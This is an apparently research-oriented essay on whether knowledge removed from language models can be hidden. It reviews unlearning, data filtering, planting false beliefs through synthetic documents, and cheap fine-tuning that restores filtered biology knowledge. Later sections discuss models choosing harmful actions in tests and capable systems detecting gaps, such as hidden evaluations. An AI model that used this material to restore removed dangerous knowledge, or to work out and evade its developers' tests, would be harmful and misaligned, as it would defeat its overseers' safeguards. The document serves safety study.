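To remove Neptune, the developer would also have to remove Triton's orbit, the number of planets, their total mass, and either the law of gravity or the part of Uranus's motion that Neptune explains. The developer would probably have to remove the orbits of the small bodies beyond Uranus too, because Neptune's gravity has shaped many of them. The model would then contain very little information about the outer solar system, and an astronomer might notice that sooner than a single missing planet.

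## What would hide the removal itself?

To hide a removal, a developer has to make the remaining knowledge look as if nothing had been removed. Removing supporting facts as well makes the target harder to work out, but it also makes the gap bigger. Refusing to discuss the target draws attention to it. Database researchers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they designed systems that had to answer questions from users who weren't fully trusted. They found two remedies, both with significant drawbacks.

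### A refusal that means yes

Suppose an employer can ask a clinic whether a job applicant has cancer. If the applicant doesn't, the clinic answers "no", because that answer does the applicant no harm. Otherwise it refuses to answer. If the employer asks about 1,000 applicants and 20 have cancer, it gets 980 answers of "no" and 20 refusals. Anyone who knows the clinic's rule can tell that each refusal means "yes".

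*Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets* (Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet, 1983) is an early study of systems that protect secrets by refusing some questions, a subject now called *controlled query evaluation*. *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert) describes how such a system works. A program called the censor keeps a log of what the user already knows. Before the system answers a question, the censor checks whether a secret would follow from the log and the answer together. If so, the system refuses or gives a false answer.

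Biskup and Weibert assume that the user knows which facts might be secret and exactly how the censor works. Against such a user, the clinic has to refuse the question about cancer whatever the answer is. The employer then learns nothing from the 1,000 refusals, since the chance that any one applicant has cancer stays at 2%. But the 980 applicants without cancer can no longer get the clinic to confirm it.

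The clinic also has to refuse some questions about things that aren't secret. Suppose the employer knows that an applicant has either cancer or influenza, but not both. Influenza isn't secret, but answering "no" to a question about it would reveal the cancer. The clinic therefore has to refuse the question whether the answer is "yes" or "no". If it refused only when the answer was "no", the refusal would again reveal the answer.

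Even "I don't know" can reveal a secret. Suppose the clinic stops recording flu vaccinations once a patient starts cancer treatment. If an employer asks whether an applicant was vaccinated and the clinic honestly replies that it doesn't know, the employer can infer that the applicant has cancer. Biskup and Weibert describe a censor for databases with missing entries that refuses to answer in three kinds of case where the true answer would be harmless. They prove that no secure censor could work with fewer than three under the same assumptions.

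They call a system safe if, for every secret, some other possible database in which the secret is not true would have given the user the same answers. This standard is strict because it covers every series of questions a user might ask, but it ignores probabilities. Suppose the clinic refused to answer for the 20 applicants with cancer and for one healthy applicant, and nobody could tell which of the 21 was healthy. An employer who assumed that a given one had cancer would still be right 95% of the time.

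### What it costs to lie

The clinic could instead answer "no" to all 1,000 questions, and 20 of those answers would be lies. An employer who didn't know the policy wouldn't notice anything. Biskup and Weibert point out that when a system refuses to answer, the user notices at once that it is holding something back. So only lying can hide that there is a secret, although refusing can still hide what it is.

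However, people may act on the lies. Biskup and Weibert give the example of doctors and nurses, who need reliable information to choose the right medication. A system that only refuses to answer would not mislead them.

A lying censor has to protect not only each secret but also the statement "at least one of these secrets is true". Suppose cancer and AIDS are both secret, and the employer knows they are the only illnesses an applicant could have. If the clinic truthfully says the applicant is ill, it can later deny either illness but not both. To be able to deny both, it has to lie when first asked whether the applicant is ill, before the employer has mentioned either illness.

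Whether refusing or lying is better depends partly on what the user knows. *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* (Biskup, 2000) favours refusal when users don't know what the system is protecting. *Lying versus refusal for known potential secrets* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2001) compares the two when users do know. Other systems combine them. Researchers are still trying to make such systems more helpful without making them less secure. *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for databases that include general rules about their subject.

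After a developer successfully removes secrets from a language model, the model can't easily censor its own answers, because it would need those secrets to recognise which answers reveal them. The developer would have to keep a list of the secrets outside the model and check answers against it there.

### Cover stories

Some military databases show different versions of the same record to users with different security clearances. *Inference and Cover Stories*, a US National Security Agency paper from about 1992, gives the example of a plane that carries weapons. A blank cargo field might make users without clearance curious, so the database shows them a cargo of food instead. The paper describes such *cover stories* as plausible explanations that fill gaps in what these users can see.

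A cover story can fail because the truth is available elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, a database lists a reconnaissance flight as carrying medical supplies to Europe. But other unclassified tables give the flight's pilot, the pilot's organisation and the kind of mission that organisation flies, so anyone can work out the flight's real purpose.

True details in a cover story can also expose what it hides. In another example, the unclassified record lists an organisation's speciality as "language" instead of Russian, but gives its real phone number. A reader can look up the number in the phone book, find out who works there and see what they specialise in. The record includes some true details because a wrong one might make readers doubt the rest. The paper's remedy is a second cover story for the phone number.

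The way a database handles new entries can also reveal a secret. In *Polyinstantiation for Cover Stories*, Sandhu and Jajodia describe a starship called Enterprise whose existence is secret, so users without clearance see an empty table. If one of them tries to add a ship called Enterprise and the database rejects the entry because the name is taken, the rejection reveals that the secret ship exists. If the database accepts the entry, it contains two ships with the same name. One project proposed to avoid this choice by forbidding all new entries from then on. Sandhu and Jajodia conclude that designers have to prevent the conflict in advance, for example by reserving certain initial letters for secret ships.

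Cover stories also need upkeep. If a user changes the Enterprise's public record from exploring to mining, the database needs a rule for whether the secret version should change too. In an earlier paper, Sandhu and Jajodia (1991) proposed a more open approach, in which the database marks a field as "restricted" for users who are not allowed to change it. This mark differs from an empty field, so it doesn't imply that nothing is there.

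### The retrained baseline has the gap too

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, give the usual formal definition of a match between an unlearned model and a retrained baseline. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Let M be the unlearned model, A the retrained baseline and T any set of possible models, such as those that say there are eight planets. M and A are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every T,

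e^(−ε) (Pr[A ∈ T] − δ) ≤ Pr[M ∈ T] ≤ e^ε Pr[A ∈ T] + δ.

When ε and δ are both zero, the unlearned and retrained models have exactly the same probabilities. If ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and a retrained model has a 10% chance of saying there are eight planets, the unlearned model's chance must be between about 8% and 12%.

Hsu and colleagues warn that two models can meet this standard and still disagree on particular inputs. They tested image classifiers (models that identify what a picture shows) on slightly altered versions of pictures the models had supposedly forgotten. For over 7% of the forgotten pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the unlearned model still recognised altered versions better than a retrained one did. The researchers also prove that such disagreements are inevitable, but the proof assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible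 inputs, which is a strong assumption about models that are meant to match.

Those disagreements are a sign of residue. Even matching the baseline perfectly would not hide a gap, because the baseline was trained on every retained text that mentions the target or its effects. If the Neptune baseline lists seven planets after training on texts that give the number as eight, a perfectly unlearned model will do so just as often.

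Biskup and Weibert's definition suggests a better comparison, with a possible history in which nothing was removed. The removal is hidden only if that history would have produced the same model. Such a history is easy to imagine for a stranger's lunch, because there may never have been a record of what she ate. It is much harder to imagine for Neptune, because astronomers with space telescopes would have to have missed the planet. To hide the removal of Neptune, the developer would therefore also have to change the retained text.

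### Replacing Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) made an early attempt to put something in the place of removed knowledge. They wanted the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to behave as if it had never read the Harry Potter books. For each token in the books, they asked what a model that hadn't read them would have predicted. They did this because much of what a model predicts in the text has nothing to do with the books, so simply penalising correct predictions would damage other knowledge. If Harry introduces himself with "My name is Harry", for example, penalising the last word mainly harms the model's understanding of "my name is".

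They estimated this in two steps. First, they had GPT-4 list names and phrases from the books and suggest neutral replacements, about 1,500 in all. Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy", Quidditch became "Skyball" and Ron became "Tom". Llama 2 then read the altered passages and gave each possible next token a score, v. Second, the researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 further on the real books, which raised its scores for words specific to Harry Potter. They subtracted five times any increase:

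v_generic = v − 5 × max(0, v_copy − v).

For example, suppose Llama 2 gives "Ron" a score of 10 and "her" a score of 7, while the copy gives them 11 and 7 (these scores are invented). The score for "Ron" falls to 5, so "her" becomes the new target. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 to predict these new targets when it read the original books.

Removing the knowledge took about one hour on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 184,000 hours for the original training. On 300 prompts about the Harry Potter books, the model's familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Its scores on seven general tests fell by less than three percentage points. When asked to complete a sentence about Harry Potter's two best friends, the model named "a talking cat and a dragon".

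Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. For instance, the model retained the insult "Mudblood" and included Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools, though it attributed the school to a nonexistent "Harry Hex" series. They released the model so that others could look for more.

Later tests found that knowledge of the books was easy to bring back. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that a model that seemed to have unlearned Harry Potter still answered correctly when asked in Russian who he was. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) also concludes that removing him is harder than reported. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) tested this unlearning method and three others on four models, using an automated search for prompts that bring out correct references to the books. For comparison, it used a different model that hadn't been trained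 on the books, rather than a retrained copy of any of the four.

The replacements also failed to hide the removal, because they contradicted one another. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports that the model generated the claims that *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* was a mystery novel by Chris Moriarty, that J.K. Rowling hadn't written the Harry Potter series, and that no such series existed. Someone who had never heard of Harry Potter could tell from these contradictions that something was wrong.

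The method probably explains the contradictions. Eldan and Russinovich tried to keep the replacements consistent within each 512-token passage, since otherwise a character called Harry might introduce himself as Jon. But they chose new targets one passage at a time, and nothing kept those targets consistent across passages.

An observer can also mistake a true answer for a false one. The acknowledgements of *The Boy Who Survived* mention that its author thought the novelist Jasper Fforde was a hallucination until someone explained who he was. So even an unconvincing false account can make it harder to see where the model's real knowledge ends.

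Another test shows that a model can withhold the target and still make it obvious that it is hiding something. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) gives a Llama 2 reply to a question about Hermione's time-travel device as an example of correct unlearning. The model denied having heard of such a thing, but its reply included stage directions for nervous giggling and a wink. A test that checked only for the device's name would count this reply as successful unlearning.

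### How deeply a model can accept a false fact

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested whether a developer can make a false fact behave like real knowledge. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The facts came in four groups:

| Group | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge ("egregious") | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
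| Technical and plausible at first sight | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| An event before the end of the model's training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| An event after the end of the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |

They compared three methods. One put the false fact in the model's instructions, and another edited the parameters responsible for particular associations. The third, *synthetic document finetuning*, trained the model on about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that another language model had written as if the fact were true. The researchers also wrote a detailed background for each fact so that the documents would agree on its consequences, such as whether the Earth's year would have a different length if gravity followed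 an inverse cube law.

Slocum and colleagues measured the depth of an implanted belief by testing whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations represented the fact as true. One false fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether the model used this fact, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To challenge implanted facts, they told models that their training had included something false, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns.

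Models given the fact in their instructions used it in related tasks, but often abandoned it under pressure. Direct editing did badly on most of the tests. Synthetic documents worked much better, and the resulting beliefs usually survived the arguments, except for some of the egregious facts. Longer reasoning made little difference. A reasoning model with 32 billion parameters kept its implanted beliefs when it reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens, and models changed their position while reasoning in no more than 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that the reasoning model's training may not have taught it to question what it already believes, so later reasoning models might do better.

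To look for a difference inside the network, the researchers put 20 false facts and 20 true ones into a smaller version of Llama. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to tell true statements from false ones, and tested it on a subject left out of its training. The probe correctly identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It failed on all the false facts about events after the training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events, so in these cases it could not distinguish the cover story from real knowledge.

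Belief in the egregious facts was fragile. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it. Training tended to work better when the false fact was more plausible to the original model. The probability that the original model gave to answers based on the false fact accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. A likely reason is that the rest of the model's knowledge supports a law of physics far more than it supports one golfer's decision.

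Both the number and the variety of documents mattered. Models typically began to accept a false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Paraphrases of a single description were enough to change direct answers, but models used the fact in other contexts much more often when the documents were diverse. For one egregiously false fact, reducing the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 while keeping the total amount of training the same lowered the share of answers that agreed with it from 80% to 50%.

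This method can leave a trace. Some models mentioned the implanted subject when answering only distantly related questions, and could sometimes name it when told that they had recently learned something false. They named it about as often when told that the information was true, so they were probably responding to its prominence rather than its falsehood. Mixing in ordinary web text and adding a special marker to the documents during training greatly reduced this effect. But models often still revealed the fact when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, because the documents tended to describe it as surprising.

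A cover story also doesn't remove the original fact. The model that accepted 450°F for baking cakes still mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice before deciding against it, so the original temperature was still in its weights.

### Seven conditions for a traceless removal

An observer can find evidence of a removal in the model itself, in what the model still knows, or in information from elsewhere. An observer may also suspect a removal before looking at any of this. Hiding the removal from every observer would therefore require seven things:

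| Condition | What it means for Neptune |
|---|---|
| No residue | The weights contain no description of the planet |
| No method trace | The model's answers and activations show no sign of tampering |
| No remaining support | Nothing retained implies the planet, including the motion of Uranus and Triton's orbit |
| No dangling reference | Terms such as "trans-Neptunian object" are gone or have another explanation |
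| A replacement that fits everything retained | One account of a solar system with seven planets agrees with every remaining fact |
| Agreement with what the model meets later | No user, web page or photograph contradicts that account |
| No ground to suspect removal | Nothing has led the observer to expect that developers remove planets |

The replacement would be especially hard to get right. The developer could easily say that neptunium takes its name directly from the Roman god of the sea, but Triton is harder to explain. If the developer calls it a moon of Uranus, its distance from the Sun is wrong, because Triton is about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and Uranus only about 19 times. Triton's orbit also implies a planet with 17 times the mass of the Earth, while the orbits of Uranus's real moons imply 14.5. The developer could change Triton's orbit too, but would then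 have to change every text that relies on it.

Removing Triton altogether would avoid these contradictions, so deleting more of the supporting facts leaves less for the cover story to explain. But the developer would still need to explain what Voyager 2 photographed in 1989, or delete that as well. The developer also can't control what the model reads in use, and a single web search for the planets would contradict the cover story.

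Even perfect concealment can't lower an observer's existing suspicion that knowledge was removed. If a subject looks the same whether or not someone has removed it, Bayes' rule leaves the observer's initial probability unchanged. An observer who saw a 30% chance that developers had removed knowledge about pathogens would still see a 30% chance after examining the model. Biskup and Weibert report a similar result for databases, where a censor has to be more restrictive if users know what it might be protecting.

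### Which conditions have experiments met?

Data filtering leaves no method trace. It also leaves no residue if the filter catches everything, but projects like *Deep Ignorance* can't easily prove that their filters did. Among unlearning experiments, Deeb and Roger's came closest to meeting the conditions on residue and support, with two of the three methods they tried on invented birthdays. They didn't test whether an observer could detect the unlearning.

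The results are weaker for facts that other facts support. No method that Wu and colleagues tested removed enough of the supporting facts without damaging much of the model's other knowledge. Oji and colleagues' strictest deletions from Persian text would have removed most dangling references, but their model had already learned about many of the subjects from English text.

Slocum and colleagues came closest to a replacement that fits the model's other knowledge, but only for plausible facts and only on the questions they asked. No one has checked an implanted fact against everything a model retains. Slocum's models also kept their false beliefs in debate, but that doesn't meet the condition about later information, because an outside observer could easily spot a model that still answered that there are seven planets after being shown a photograph of Neptune.

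They also tested something close to the last condition by training some models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the method before implanting the false facts. These models accepted the false facts as readily as models without this training. Even a note at the top of every training document labeling it synthetic and false weakened only the egregious beliefs. But they measured whether the models accepted the facts, not whether the models detected that someone had tampered with their knowledge.

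No experiment described here met all seven conditions for the same target. They would be easiest to meet for a fact like the stranger's lunch. The developer could delete the only sentence about it before training, and would need no cover story as long as nobody asked the model why the fact was missing.

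## Does a removal have to be undetectable to be useful?

A removal can often be useful even if it is detectable. A developer who wants to keep dangerous knowledge from a model's users can announce the removal, because the difficulty of restoring the knowledge still holds those users back. Secrecy also seems to matter little when the aim is to change how a model behaves. It matters most when a developer wants a very capable system to stay ignorant of something it could look up or work out once it knew to try.

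### Keeping knowledge from people

Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon already knows which subject to ask about, so they gain little from noticing that the model lacks that knowledge. The removal works if they can't easily make the model useful again.

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They left one model's training text unfiltered. For the others, they dropped every document in the main stage of training that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, or 8.4% of the documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and they showed no clear loss of general knowledge.

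The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, the kind that the exam questions came from. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text, failed early in the same attack. In its blog post about *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI calls the result resistance, not robustness, because it expects that enough good text would eventually restore the knowledge.

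The filtered models could still use the information when someone supplied it. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions that another language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

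The researchers point out that anyone who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. That is a fair reply about single facts, but a model that reads and combines many papers might still save someone a lot of work. The same weakness can be useful to a company that runs its model on its own servers, since the company could give a database of the missing material only to trusted users.

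To replace the filtered-out knowledge, the researchers had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false content and mixed the results into the training text. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers did not form a coherent account, and that training on them made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

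### Filters that leave obvious holes

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and removed medical knowledge from them. In the strictest version, they replaced each medical word in the training text with a marker for hidden text, so the models learned from sentences with visible holes. This filter worked best, even though its removals were obvious. With it, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For filtering whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

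Token filtering was also harder to undo. To bring the largest model back to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed 13 times as much medical text after token filtering as after representation misdirection, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

A model's ability to recognise the missing subject can be useful. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on the activations of their filtered models, and it distinguished medical words from others almost as well as it did in an unfiltered model. They then trained the models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with the strict token filter refused these about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

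Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models were separating familiar text from unfamiliar text. This would explain why the classifiers had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. Separating text this way is close to detecting a gap, but it doesn't show exactly what is missing. The classifier also needed labelled examples, and the models were never asked whether anything was missing. A gap that the model can detect is an advantage for a developer who wants it to decline dangerous questions.

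In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) let a model learn the target knowledge and then removed it. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved parts. The researchers switched these parts off for some of the other articles so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

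This method still works well despite labelling mistakes, because unlabelled text about the target tends to change the reserved part anyway. In a smaller test, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, but left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The model learned about as much from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would from one million. However, the Wikipedia model needed 5–6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

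An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the Wikipedia model's knowledge. The attacker needed the same number after a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, but only a seventh as many after representation misdirection. Unless the developer trimmed the model afterwards, anyone who downloaded it could see the block of zeros and know that someone had removed something, but the zeros would not help them restore it.

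### The price of restoring the knowledge

A removal that is easy to detect may be hard or easy to undo. Glarou and Jaggi measured the damage to medical knowledge and the amount of medical text that repaired it. The table shows their results for models with about one billion parameters. Loss measures error, and the second column shows how much higher it was than in an unfiltered model.

| Treatment | Rise in loss on medical questions | Medical text needed to undo it |
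|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then representation misdirection | 4.69 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during training | 4.09 | 2.09 million tokens |

A model trained with document filtering alone is a retrained baseline, so the extra loss in the last two rows is a method trace. Both of those treatments left a large trace, but only the one in the last row made the knowledge much harder to restore. A developer who cared only about leaving no trace would have to give up the most durable of the four treatments.

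Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 20 novels' worth of text, and 0.10 million is about one novel's worth. Both are far below the 92 million tokens in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, but the studies used different texts, models and attack settings, so only comparisons within a study are very informative.

The computing needed to undo a removal also costs little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences instead of text. Filtering hurt the larger models more and cost more to undo in them, but even for the largest, with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for $47 to $79 of computing time. The researchers estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*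 would cost less than $100 if the attacker had a suitable collection of text.

That proviso may be the main protection. *Deep Ignorance* puts the cost of making the collection of biology papers and exam questions used in its experiments at more than $200,000, thousands of times the cost of the computation. A collection of dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, because fewer people have the expertise. The researchers therefore kept their filtered-out documents private, although they published their models, their code and a description of the filter. An attacker could know exactly which subject was missing and still lack the text to restore it.

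### What developers say about their filters

Some developers announce what they have left out of a model's training data. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins.

Developers of language models tend to be less specific. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives broad categories but no amounts, and mentions that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. In 2025, Anthropic described an experiment that used a classifier to find and remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data.

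*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers often leave out how much data they filtered and how much computation this took, which makes their results hard to compare. Publishing those amounts would hardly help an attacker who already knows the subject, but it would give later models more evidence that their own training text may have been filtered.

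### Knowing about bad behaviour and expecting it

A developer may also filter text to change how a model tends to behave. In 2025, Alex Turner argued that training a model to predict text about AI systems with bad goals might make the model more likely to adopt those goals. One possible remedy is to filter out such text, for example discussion of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI.

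Turner accepted that a sufficiently smart model might infer that someone had filtered out the book. He suspected the model would still not start behaving as Bostrom assumed, but he said he did not know and proposed testing this. He compared filtering to training a model on more mathematics than code, which nobody would call an attempt to hide how much code exists.

The commenter Raemon replied that the effect might matter for the first systems slightly more intelligent than people, but probably would not determine the outcome for far more capable ones. Raemon expected a system to rediscover bad behaviour as it became more competent, even if developers avoided any early bias towards it. Raemon also wanted slightly superhuman systems to help make later ones safe, which would require them to know how AI systems can go wrong. Another commenter asked how a model's ignorance of deception could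 ever last.

Turner answered that they had misunderstood him. His argument depended on whether training a model on claims that AI systems deceive people made it more likely to deceive people, not on whether it eventually learned that deception exists. Raemon thought they probably agreed about current models, but did not think it mattered very much if systems less intelligent than people were deceptive.

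The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which systems matter. Turner argues that a model that rediscovers the missing idea doesn't necessarily acquire the behaviour, just as someone can read about arson without wanting to set fires. Raemon objects that a very capable system might come to behave badly for reasons of its own, whatever it had read. If Raemon is right, even an undetectable removal would not prevent the behaviour.

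### Training models on stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested Turner's idea by training four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the first on ordinary text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with unfavourable text about other intelligent non-human beings, which removed about 9% of the documents. The other two had ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems that behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

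The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between a safe action and a harmful one that would help it reach its goals. They wrote the invented documents around the same situations as one set of questions, and kept a second set separate. The table gives the share of harmful choices:

| Training text | Questions matching the invented documents | Separate questions |
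|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Tice and colleagues therefore doubt that developers need to find and remove every unfavourable text about AI, and recommend adding good examples instead.

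The last row is also the best evidence that a filter can still serve this purpose if the model detects it. That model had read everything the filter would have removed, including the stories about dangerous AI, and still made the fewest harmful choices. A filtered model that worked out what was missing would at most regain knowledge that the best-behaved model already had. However, the filtered model had no extra good examples to offset that knowledge, and nobody tested whether its behaviour would change if it learned what its developers had left out.

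The first model's 45% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so it may show indecision more than a preference for harm. The models also only chose between written descriptions, which may not predict how they would act. The effect lasted through the usual later training in helpfulness and safety. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples still chose the harmful option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra stories about bad AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, so more text about bad behaviour does not always make a model worse.

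Other work suggests that filtering works better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* discusses earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text sometimes resisted manipulation less well than unfiltered ones. The paper's explanation is that a model needs precise facts to answer a question about virology, but not to be rude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better in broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. These weaknesses of filtering are unrelated to whether anyone can detect the removal.

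### Keeping a capable system ignorant

It is much harder to keep a very capable system from knowing something, as Soares argued. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger distinguishes information that is very hard to rediscover from information that a system would recover given enough time to think.

Arbitrary choices belong to the first kind. If a developer picks 100 test questions at random from a pool of 10,000, there are about 10²⁴¹ possible selections, and a system can't infer the right one from the pool. It may detect that someone has withheld the selection, just as anyone can see that a phone number is missing from a contact list. The developer has to keep the selection from leaking but doesn't need to hide that it exists.

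The fact that developers test their systems before release is information of the second kind. A system that knew how companies test other products could probably guess it. Removing such a fact would delay the system, but perhaps not for long. To use invented figures, if working something out would take a person ten years, a system that thought 50 times as fast would need about ten weeks. The delay also shrinks as systems improve, so a removal that was adequate for one model may not be for its successor.

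Noticing the gap does harm here because it gives the system something to investigate. The Neptune model might encounter data on the motion of Uranus for years without treating it as important. Once it suspected that someone had removed a planet, it would have a reason to check every orbit for signs of the missing planet, and to search the web for it if it had access.

### How long does ignorance last?

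A deployed model with a search tool can also find the missing knowledge without noticing any gap. The Neptune model might look up the date of a space mission and find the planet's name on the page. *Deep Ignorance*'s test with supplied abstracts suggests that a filtered model could use what it found almost as well as an unfiltered one. Reading a page does not change a language model's weights, so the model would be ignorant again in its next conversation. But the knowledge would last if the system kept notes, or if the developer later trained the model on records of its work.

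Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse. A large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from a few documents that the filter missed or a few examples found with a search tool. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists a related question as unresolved, whether harmful capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved.

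Thomas Kwa, another AI safety researcher, has asked how anyone would know when such ignorance had ended. The developer could question the system regularly, but a question about Neptune contains the planet's name, so the developer would have to ask a separate copy and delete the conversation. A correct answer would show that the ignorance had ended but not when, so a developer who checked monthly could have relied on it for weeks too long. A wrong answer would be weak evidence that the ignorance continued, since models often fail to recall facts stored in their weights.

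Rathi and Radford see a benefit in filtering even if very capable models can make up for the missing knowledge. A model without that knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length in writing, which would give monitoring software much more text to examine than a short answer would. The removal would then help a developer notice when the model is working something out, although it would not permanently keep the knowledge from the model.

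### Secrecy, delay or cost

Whether a removal has to be traceless depends on what the observer could do after noticing it:

| Purpose | What changes if someone notices the gap | What the removal needs |
|---|---|---|
| Denying dangerous knowledge to users | Little, because they already know what they want | A high cost of restoring the knowledge |
| Shaping how a model behaves | Probably little, though nobody has tested it | A lasting effect on what the model tends to do |
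| Keeping arbitrary details from a capable system | Little, because thought alone cannot supply them | Protection against leaks |
| Keeping a capable system from something it can look up or work out | The system gains a reason to look for it | No trace, or a plan that needs only a delay |

Private facts are an exception to the first row. Their removal may need to be undetectable, because a refusal can reveal the secret, as in Au and colleagues' example of the medical chatbot.

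For the last purpose, a developer who needs permanent ignorance must meet all the conditions for a traceless removal, and no experiment has met them all for even one target. It is more realistic to ask how long the ignorance has to last. If a system only has to stay unaware of a test until the test is over, that takes days or weeks, and the developer can cut off its web access for that long. If the system must never learn that such tests exist, the removal has to survive everything the system later reads and infers.
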